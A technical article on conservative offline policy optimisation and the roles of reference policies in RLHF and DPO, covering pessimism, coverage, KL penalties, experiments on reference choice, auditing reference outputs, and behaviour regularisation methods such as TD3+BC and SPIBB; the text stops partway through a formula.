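# Reference behaviour as an anchor in conservative offline policy optimisation

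## Why optimisation on a fixed dataset needs a reference

Offline policy optimisation is the search for a good way of acting using only records of past behaviour. A hospital may want to use years of treatment records to find a better dosing rule, but be unable to try candidate rules on patients. A company training a chatbot may have a few hundred thousand human judgements of answers that earlier chatbots wrote. In both cases an algorithm looks for the rule that scores best on the records, and that rule tends to perform worse than its score suggests. Conservative methods try to limit this shortfall, many of them by tying the search to reference outputs, which are actions or answers that people already accept, such as the decisions of experienced doctors or the work of careful human writers.

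### The setting

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning to act from rewards, a policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ of taking each action $y$ in state $x$. A reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that measures how good the action was. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an offline dataset as a static collection of logged samples from one or more behaviour policies, which may be unknown. The learner cannot collect more data.

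A language model fits this scheme with little adjustment. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode ends there. Theorists call such a one-step problem a contextual bandit. The value of a policy is then just its average reward over prompts drawn from some distribution $\rho$:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how chatbots are usually trained. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate good answers written by people, which produces the starting model for the later steps. Next, annotators compare pairs of answers, because comparing is easier than writing an ideal answer. In one pair from the PRISM dataset, the question was who the South African president is.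 One model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then adjust the policy to raise that score.

The step from choices to scores usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depend only on the gap between their rewards:

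$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$y_1$ wins half the time at a gap of 0, about 73% of the time at a gap of 1, and about 95% of the time at a gap of 3. Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Under this formula, adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no probability, so we can learn only differences in reward from comparisons, not absolute levels. If an answer appears in only one comparison and wins, the fit keeps improving as the gap between the two answers' rewards widens, so that comparison alone doesn't prevent the winner's reward from rising as far as the model permits.

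### How maximisation selects errors

In an example adapted from *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), a prompt has eleven possible answers, which, for simplicity, graders score directly. Answer A always gets 0.5 and appears in the dataset 100 times. Each of the other ten gets a 1 from a quarter of graders and a 0 from the rest, so its true average score is 0.25, and it appears once. The chance that at least one of these ten received a 1 in the dataset is $1-0.75^{10}$, or about 94%. When that happens, a policy that maximises the estimated score will always give a rare answer with an estimate of 1, and will score on average half of what A would have. More gradings of A would not prevent this, because its estimate is already correct.

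Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value introduces bias even when each individual estimate is unbiased. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) attributes this bias to a spurious correlation between the chosen policy and the errors in the estimates. For a policy fixed in advance, the error averages out to zero. But optimisation chooses a policy using those same estimates, and a policy can rank highest either because it is good or because its error is large and positive. The chosen policy's error is therefore positive on average. Rarely tried actions are affected most because their estimates vary most. For example, if ten actions are all worth exactly 0 and the dataset contains one trial of each with standard normal noise, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.5.

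Overestimates and underestimates do not do equal harm. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that separates them. Let $f$ be the true objective with its best choice at $x^*$, and let $\hat f$ be the estimate with its best choice at $\hat x$. Then

$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\;\le\;\inf_x\big([f(x^*)-f(x)]+[f(x)-\hat f(x)]\big)+\sup_x\big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\big)$$

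The first term is small if the estimate is not far too low for at least one good choice, but the last term is small only if the estimate is not far too high for any choice. One bad overestimate is enough to ruin the result, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse.

Buckman and colleagues extend the bandit example to 1,000 actions, where the first is worth 0.99 and has 10,000 trials, and the rest are worth 0.01 and have one trial each. Picking the action with the highest average then fails almost every time. They concede that this looks contrived, but point out that the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so in a problem with many states most policies are "rarely tried" in any dataset of practical size, and most of them are also bad. Text is at least as extreme, because people will only ever grade a few of the possible answers to a prompt.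 The curse eases when the data are varied enough. Buckman and colleagues cite experiments on Atari games in which unguarded methods did well on very large, diverse datasets and collapsed on smaller or narrower ones.

In language model training, the same failure is called overoptimisation. The estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

### Pessimism, coverage and distance

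The general remedy is pessimism, which judges a policy by the worst value that the data still allow. If $\mathcal{R}_D$ is the set of reward functions that fit the dataset acceptably well, the pessimistic value is

$$V_{\text{low}}(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The learner assigns each policy the lowest score that any plausible reward function would give it, then picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest assigned score.

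A short argument in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) explains why this works. Write the shortfall of $\hat\pi$ against the best policy $\pi^*$ as a sum of three gaps:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^*)-V_{\text{low}}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[V_{\text{low}}(\pi^*)-V_{\text{low}}(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[V_{\text{low}}(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle gap cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest low score. If the true reward lies in $\mathcal{R}_D$, a low score never exceeds the true value, so the last gap cannot be positive either. This leaves only the first gap, which depends on how precisely the data determine the value of $\pi^*$, and not on errors about other policies.

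A simple penalty is enough to rank A first among the eleven answers. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* subtracts $\sqrt{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)/(2N)}$ from each average, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of answers, $N$ the number of times the dataset contains the answer, and $\delta$ the accepted chance of error. With $\delta=0.1$, the penalty is 0.16 for A and 1.64 for an answer seen once, which lowers A's score to 0.34 and the lucky answer's to −0.64.

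Coverage expresses how well the dataset represents the outputs that a given policy would produce. With $\pi_{\text{data}}$ for the behaviour policy, and the same prompts in training and use, a standard measure for one-step problems is

$$C^{\pi}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the largest ratio of an output's probability under $\pi$ to its frequency in the data, so smaller values mean better coverage. In the example, always giving A has a coefficient of 110/100, or 1.1, while always giving one of the rare answers has a coefficient of 110. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when the best policy's coefficient is infinite, the data alone cannot support consistent improvement. Unguarded maximisation needs good coverage of every policy it might choose, whereas pessimism needs it only for the policy one hopes to match. With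 the count-based penalty, the remaining shortfall shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{C^{\pi}/N}$, where $N$ is now the size of the whole dataset.

The third quantity, KL divergence, measures how far one policy has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the average log ratio of an output's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, taken over outputs sampled from $\pi$. Identical policies have a divergence of 0. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 answers and $\pi$ always gives one of them, the divergence is $\log 1000$, about 6.9. Because the divergence is an average, it can stay small even when a few rare outputs have enormous ratios, whereas the coverage coefficient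 would be large.

Recent work ties this distance to the amount of data. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that true reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and later stalls or declines. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the number of comparisons, $M$. In its theory the achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $K$ is the permitted divergence, so moving much further than about $\log M$ brings no dependable gain. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ by training smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 choices made by a large one, which stood in for human annotators. The square-root-logarithmic curve fitted well, but for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact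 shape. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%, so more preference data will help, but we should not expect it to remove the need to limit divergence.

The argument so far does not strictly require a reference. Jin and colleagues obtain their guarantees without requiring the learned policy to resemble the one that collected the data. In practice, though, their penalty needs a trustworthy measure of uncertainty for every action. Counting worked for eleven answers, but it fails for free text, where almost every new answer has a count of zero. Buckman and colleagues described how to measure such uncertainty in neural networks as an open question. They also show that a penalty on distance from known behaviour, which is easier to compute, amounts to a crude uncertainty penalty. Because it is crude, even unlimited data do not guarantee that the method will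 find the best policy.

References have two further uses. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward, so subtracting the value of a known policy gives the estimate a meaningful zero. A starting model also has skills from earlier training that the reward model may not measure, so there is reason to stay close to it even where the reward model is accurate.

### What "reference" can mean

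The literature uses the one word for several jobs, and they need separate symbols.

| Role | Symbol | Job | What the method needs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data (behaviour policy) | $\pi_{\text{data}}$ | Produced the outputs in the dataset | Only the dataset; the policy may be unknown |
| Starting model | $\pi_0$ | Supplies the parameters from which training begins | The model itself |
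| Distance target | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Marks the point from which KL divergence counts | Probabilities for any output |
| Comparison policy | $\pi_{\text{base}}$ | Supplies the estimated value to subtract | Outputs to score |
| Imitation target | $\pi_{\text{im}}$ | Supplies outputs that training makes more probable | Outputs to copy |

Human-written answers can be used directly for comparison or imitation, but not as a distance target, because nobody knows how likely a person would have been to write some other sentence. A developer who wants to measure distance from human writing must first train a model on it.

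The same policy often serves several roles. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) start from a fine-tuned model and also measure distance from it, so $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same. They use a second policy as both the comparison policy and the imitation target. In their experiments, the preferred answers in the dataset serve as this second policy.

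The most harmful confusion is between the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the behaviour policy that produced the data, $\pi_{\text{data}}$. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) treats offline preference optimisation as an older offline reinforcement learning objective with two changes, one of which replaces the behaviour policy with the reference policy. This is harmless if the two policies are alike, but Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that they often are not. The answers in UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and developers use them to train much smaller models without access to GPT-4's probabilities. A penalty on distance from the small model then discourages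 GPT-4's style of answer, which the data cover well. It does not discourage answers that the small model gives often but the dataset lacks, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Barla and colleagues respond by training several copies on separate parts of the data and favouring answers on which the copies agree, though they still measure distance from the starting model.

### The decisions in practice

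To anchor a policy, a developer must first decide whose outputs to trust and how good those outputs are, then how to use them in training. Training can reduce the reward as the policy moves away from the reference outputs, or it can use them to define a comparison policy that the trained policy should match even in the worst case the data allow. The outputs can also serve as examples that the scoring model learns to rate highly, or as text to imitate alongside the preference data, and some methods combine these uses. Before training, the developer should check that the dataset covers both the reference and the hoped-for improvement, since an anchor cannot make up for missing data. The anchor also needs enough weight to prevent overoptimisation, but not so much that the policy only copies the reference. After training, the developer has to compare the new policy with its reference on fresh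 prompts, using a judge other than the reward model that guided training. The developer can then assess how much the reference outputs contributed to the result and which risks they did not address.

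## Choosing the source and quality of reference outputs

Reference outputs can come from people, from models or from records of past decisions. These sources differ in price and in their usual faults, and only some of them provide the log-probabilities needed to compute a KL penalty.

| Source | Cost | What the developer knows of its quality | Typical defect | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
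| Human-written answers | Skilled labour for each prompt | Little until someone rates them | Omissions, and facts that the prompt does not contain | No |
| Samples from the starting model | Computing time | Equal to the model's present level | Nothing new to imitate | Yes |
| Preferred answers in comparison pairs | None beyond the comparisons | Better than one other answer | Both answers may be bad, or the label wrong | Only if an accessible model wrote them |
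| Logged actions | Almost none | Past results, if anyone recorded them | Other goals or old circumstances | Rarely |
| Incumbent policy that can be queried | Keeping it running | Its record in use | Mistakes built into the existing rule | Sometimes |
| Samples from a stronger model | Fees or computing time | Benchmark scores | May differ too much from the trained model | Only if the model is open |

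Human-written answers can be flawed references because their writers often knew things that the model does not. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* used hotel managers' replies to online reviews. A manager might mention a repair or a refund that the guest's review left out, and a model that imitates such replies learns to invent similar details. To prevent this, the researchers extracted these facts from each reply and added them to the prompt. Because they had only one reply per review, they used GPT-4 to build the comparison pairs, with the human reply as the preferred answer.

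A preferred answer was only the better of two, so it may still be unacceptable, and the label itself may be wrong. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that human preference labels often contain errors and inconsistencies, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) points out that training moves the policy towards worse answers if most people would actually favour the rejected answer. Labels from a strong model cost less than human ones. For Tülu 3, an openly documented chatbot, GPT-4o rated answers to 271,000 prompts for about $10,000, or roughly four cents a prompt.

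Logged actions take almost no effort to obtain, but the system that produced them may have been performing a different task. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of robot datasets that record activities other than the target task, where outperforming the logging policy is meaningless. Logs also go out of date, as when a reply apologises for building work that has since finished.

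Their method assumes a reference policy that the developer can query at any state, such as an engineered driving rule already in use. Such a policy can supply an action even for situations that a log doesn't cover. A developer without one can train a model to imitate the log and query that instead, but the model will repeat the log's mistakes.

### What each role demands

Imitation needs only reference outputs, but the policy copies any faults in them. Subtracting the reference's score as a baseline also requires a scoring model, but can be less sensitive to the quality of the reference. With a single fixed reward model, subtracting that score from every answer to a prompt leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so a poor reference does no harm in that case. Reference quality matters more when a method is guaranteed to do no worse than the reference, because a bad policy can meet that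 guarantee if the reference is bad.

Some methods use the reference's score as a target. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, replace the usual reward with

$$-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{d}})\big)^2$$

where $y_{\text{d}}$ is a human demonstration. If the demonstration scores 2, an answer that scores 5 receives −9, the same as an answer that scores −1. The policy then gains nothing from inflating its score, but it also gains nothing from being better than the demonstration, so the quality of the demonstrations limits what training can aim for.

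References can also guide a judge, which again requires only outputs and a model to assess answers against them. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Each model then judged pairs of answers with the DeepSeek-V3 answer in view, and trained on its own verdicts. This second stage added 20.2 points on average on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a strong model judges answers to about 800 instructions. Most of that gain did not depend on showing the judge the references, since the same procedure without them ended only 5.3 points lower.

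Whereas a KL penalty needs the reference's log-probability for any output, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs it only for answers already in the dataset. DPO trains the policy on comparison pairs without a separate reward model, by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

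Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is tied to the reference. Reference outputs enter DPO through both the model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the preferred answers, and researchers have varied each separately.

### Experiments that change the reference model

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter starting models on the same 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The starting models were a fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Tulu 2, which descends from Llama 2. They changed only the reference model and the strength $\beta$, and reported the best AlpacaEval 2 score for each reference.

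| Reference model | Its own score | Mistral-based policy | Tulu 2 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| The starting model itself | 7.57 or 8.50 | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

The strongest reference was not the best one for the Mistral-based policy, and the Mistral reference left Tulu 2 slightly worse than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained, since each policy did best with a related model as its reference. The two models can use different tokenizers, as Tulu 2 and Llama 3 do. But two starting models are weak evidence for this rule, and Tulu 2's gain over using itself as the reference was only 0.7 points.

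A later experiment found that the choice of reference model hardly mattered. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with each of seven references, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and with weighted mixtures of all seven. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, six of the seven single references beat every mixture. On UltraFeedback, only one mixture beat the single references, and by a small margin. They conclude that the reference mainly keeps the text coherent, while the model learns almost entirely from the preference pairs.

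Wu and Echarghaoui's measure may miss real differences, though. They counted how often the trained model gave the preferred answer a higher probability per token than the rejected one, and did not judge the text the model wrote. Ranking accuracy can rise while the quality of the text falls. When Liu and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.005 for the Mistral-based policy, the share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 60.5% to 70.4%, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 16.25 to 12.36. Wu and Echarghaoui also used only 5,000 training pairs and a very small policy.

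The reference need not come from outside. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, train a model once on the preference data, then return to the starting model and train again with the first result as the reference. Their explanation is that the reference decides how much each pair counts. In DPO's gradient, every pair carries the weight

$$\lambda=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

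If the policy and the reference start out identical, every pair begins with a weight of 0.5. A reference that has already trained on the pairs gives more weight to those it learned to rank correctly. A difference of 2 inside the brackets gives a weight of 0.88, and a difference of −2 gives 0.12.

The method raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers, by an average of 2.5 points across four models of 3 or 7 billion parameters. Extra computing does not explain the gain, since Llama3.2-3B-Instruct scored 36.3 after one pass of ordinary DPO, 35.2 after two, and 39.3 after one pass with the new reference. However, one Qwen model lost half a point on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark.

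The starting model is therefore a sensible default for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A developer with the compute for more runs could also try the model from a first round of training, or a stronger model from the same family as the starting model. There is little reason to use the strongest model available as the reference.

### Experiments that change the preferred answers

The quality of the preferred answers has a larger and more consistent effect. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a large reward model. They then trained the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on different pairings. When the worst answer was always the rejected one, raising the preferred answer from second-worst to best increased the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best answer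 was always preferred, the score varied only from 33.6 to 36.5 as the rejected answer changed.

Improving the preferred answer also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected answer, so the two effects were tested separately. Changing the gap while keeping the preferred answers identical made a difference of 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the preferred answers while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

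Their theory explains why preferred answers act much like text to imitate. Suppose that preferred answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected answers, independently, from $\pi_l$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If $\beta=1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and training reproduces $\pi_w$. In a similar test, Pan and colleagues kept the best answers as the preferred ones and drew the rejected ones from the policy as it trained. The resulting policy scored 37.6, against 35.8 for plain imitation of the same preferred answers.

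Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from the same Tülu 3 model but reached a different conclusion. They paired answers from seven Qwen 2.5 models in all 21 combinations, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred, and averaged the results over eleven benchmarks. Improving the preferred answers helped until they were about as good as those of the model being trained, but added little beyond that. Preferring a 3-billion-parameter model's answers over a 1.5-billion-parameter model's raised the average from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's own preference data, which includes answers from far stronger models, gave 63.0.

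Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the change that added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 added only 3.4 on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 1.1 on school mathematics problems. An average dominated by knowledge and mathematics tests would show a smaller effect. Geng and colleagues also compared only the best dataset for each level of preferred answer, which may have made the differences between levels look smaller. Both experiments suggest that preferred answers far below the model's own level are not worth using. Better answers than these seem to help mainly when the aim is good conversation.

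Strong answers can harm a policy when they are used as the rejected outputs. When Geng and colleagues trained a policy to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter model over those from 32- or 14-billion-parameter models in the same family, the policy became worse than its starting point. They suspect that it learned to avoid answers that were much better than its own.

### When the model already writes better than its references

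This problem appeared early in machine translation, because developers have long trained and graded translation systems against human translations. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) compares model translations with the human references in FLORES-200, a respected dataset. In one example, the human reference omits part of the source text, and the models' translations are better. In the preference data of *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024), most of the preferred translations came from ChatGPT, and a significant share of the human translations were rejected.

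Such comparisons often rely on automatic scores that need no reference, and these favour machine text. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) reports that nearly every model outscored the human reference summaries on one such measure across two summarisation datasets. So a low score is weaker evidence against a human translation than an error any bilingual reader can see, such as a missing clause. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) proposes raising the quality of human references instead, and provides a set of English-to-Czech translations meant to represent the best that people can do.

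Imitating weaker references can make a model worse. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only the UltraFeedback answers from models clearly weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Imitating the preferred answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. In a separate test, imitating its own answers also lowered the model's average, to 62.7.

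DPO can gain from weak pairs because it follows the difference between the two answers. In a simplified version with linear classifiers, Geng and colleagues measure skill by $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between a classifier's parameters and the correct ones. Write $\alpha_0$ for the student, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the teachers that supply the preferred and rejected labels. The useful part of the training signal is

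$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)$$

Only the gap between the teachers matters, so both can be worse than the student. The second factor shrinks as the student improves, from 0.75 at $\alpha_0=0.5$ to 0.19 at $\alpha_0=0.9$. Noise from the teachers' own errors can still exceed the signal, although in high dimensions those errors rarely align with the student's.

The same mechanism makes such pairs a bad anchor. In another of their experiments, a model that normally wrote about six bold headings per answer learned to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. It then wrote 81 on average, turning nearly every word into a heading. Imitating the answers with three headings brought the number down to 4.4. A pair shows which way to change the model's behaviour but not how far, so the limit must come from elsewhere, such as a KL penalty towards the starting model.

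A developer whose model writes better than its references should stop training it to imitate them and should not automatically label the human answer as the preferred one. When Geng and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama to prefer a smaller Llama model's answers over its own, its average score fell to 63.2. Training it to prefer its own answers raised the average to 64.3. Their weaker answers came from models, however, and they leave open whether pairs of human answers could improve a model that writes better than people do.

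### Auditing the references

An audit should begin with a separate random sample from each source, because the overall average can be good even if one source is bad. If 10% of 200 sampled references from a source are unacceptable, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points. Prompts on subjects where facts change quickly should also be sampled separately.

People who know the subject should then judge whether they would be content for the system to give each reference answer today, before they see any alternative. Asking which of two answers is better would repeat the weakness of preference data. Raters should also record why an answer fails, because a reference that contains facts missing from the prompt may need only a fuller prompt, as with the hotel replies, while a wrong or outdated answer needs replacing.

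Next, the starting model should answer the same prompts several times, since a single sample may be unusually good or bad. Raters compare these answers with the reference blind and in random order. If the model wins most comparisons, the references are unsuitable for imitation, even if raters found nearly all of them acceptable.

Human raters cannot cover a whole dataset, so a model will usually have to judge the rest, and its verdicts need checking against the human ones. Across eleven open models and five datasets, Shi and colleagues found that judges with a plain prompt agreed with human choices 72.3% of the time. Showing the judge an answer by GPT-4o, with detailed instructions on how to use it, raised this to 79.1%. The instructions mattered more than the quality of the answer. Under an older prompt, agreement with human choices was 74.0% when the judge saw GPT-4o's answer and 73.3%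 when it saw one it had written itself. The detailed instructions present the supplied answer as correct and discourage content beyond it, so an auditor must not supply the reference under test, because if that reference had left something out, the judge would mark down a more complete answer.

For the last step, *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model to filter the dataset. Before each pass through the data, the current policy answers every prompt, and the reward model scores that answer and the dataset's preferred answer. If the policy's answer scores higher, the method permanently removes the pair. The filter focuses on preferred answers because mistakes there do more harm. Raising the probability of a bad answer takes probability away from good ones, while lowering the probability of one good answer leaves many others available.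 In the paper's experiments, on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, filtered DPO outperformed ordinary DPO.

The rule has a weakness when the references are there to guard against errors in the reward model. If the reward model overrates the policy's answers, the filter will discard sound references exactly where the policy most needs them. Raters should therefore look at a sample of the discarded pairs before training goes ahead. A softer version keeps every reference but multiplies its imitation loss by

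$$w=\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{reference}})-\bar r(x)\big)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of several answers from the starting model. A reference that scores 3 points below that average keeps about 5% of its weight, and one that scores 3 points above keeps 95%.

Which references to discard also depends on their role. A reference slightly below the model's level should be dropped from the imitation set, but Geng and colleagues' results suggest that it can still be useful as the preferred answer in a pair if the rejected answer is clearly worse. References that raters found wrong or harmful should be dropped from both the imitation set and the preference pairs.

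## Penalising distance from the reference

Once a developer has chosen a reference, the simplest way to use it is to charge the policy for moving away from it. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,\hat r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,D(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $D$ is some measure of distance between policies, and $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of distance. A weight of zero gives unguarded maximisation, and a very large one keeps the policy at the reference. Methods of this kind differ mainly in how they measure distance, and in whether distance costs the same everywhere or more where the data are thin.

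### Behaviour regularisation in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the reference is usually the behaviour policy, and researchers call the penalty behaviour regularisation. Many tasks have several steps, so an action also affects later rewards. The algorithm therefore learns a function $Q(x,y)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $y$ in state $x$, and adjusts the policy towards actions with high $Q$. For actions that don't appear in the data, $Q$ may be far too high.

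Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding one term to TD3, an existing algorithm for controlling robots. Their version, TD3+BC, maximises the average over recorded states and actions of

$$\lambda\,Q(x,\pi(x))-(\pi(x)-y)^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{2.5}{\text{average of }|Q|}$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the action that the policy chooses. The second part is an imitation term, which charges the policy for the squared difference between its action and the recorded one. Dividing by the average size of $Q$ keeps the balance between the two parts the same whether a task counts its rewards in single points or in thousands.

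On 15 datasets from three simulated robots, TD3+BC averaged 65.3 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, while imitation alone averaged 39.7. Fisher-BRC, a more elaborate method, averaged 65.0 but took over two hours to train, compared with 39 minutes for TD3+BC. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline. However, TD3+BC's results depend heavily on the behaviour policy. It averaged 108 on expert data but 7.5 on data from random policies, partly because random data contain few good actions and partly because a policy close to a random one can't be good. Even trained policies with a good average sometimes failed badly in single episodes, as did those of every other offline method that Fujimoto and Gu tested.

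TD3+BC belongs to a family of methods that Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) call BRAC in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the penalty can go into the policy update, as in TD3+BC, or into the value estimate as well. The difference matters when an ordinary action leads to a state where the policy would then take an action missing from the dataset. A penalty in the value estimate lowers the estimated value of the first action in this case, but a penalty in the policy update alone does not.

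Wu and colleagues compared these options on four simulated robots, with five datasets of a million steps for each. Including the penalty in the value estimate worked slightly better. They found no consistent difference between KL divergence and two alternative distances when they tuned the learning rate and penalty weight separately for each. KL performed worse when they reused the settings that suited one of the alternatives. They tuned by testing policies in the simulator, which a developer with only a fixed dataset cannot do. They also found that the learned $Q$ values were a poor guide to which policy was best.

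*BRAC+* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, learned $Q$ values can grow without limit even when the policy update is penalised. It adds a second penalty to the training of $Q$ to prevent this.

All these penalties depend on how the recorded actions are distributed, not on how many there are. An action that makes up a tenth of the records for a state receives the same penalty whether that tenth is one record or ten thousand. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that ties the policy to the reference only where data are scarce. If an action occurs fewer than $N_\wedge$ times in the records for a state, the new policy must give it the same probability as the behaviour policy did. All the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.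 For example, if the behaviour policy gave four actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the last two fall below the threshold, SPIBB copies the 0.2 and the 0.1 and gives the other 0.7 to whichever of the first two has the higher estimated value.

In return, SPIBB offers a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's value falls short of the behaviour policy's by at most

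$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N_\wedge}}-\big(\text{estimated improvement}\big),\qquad L=|\mathcal X|\log 2+\log\frac{2|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|}{\delta}$$

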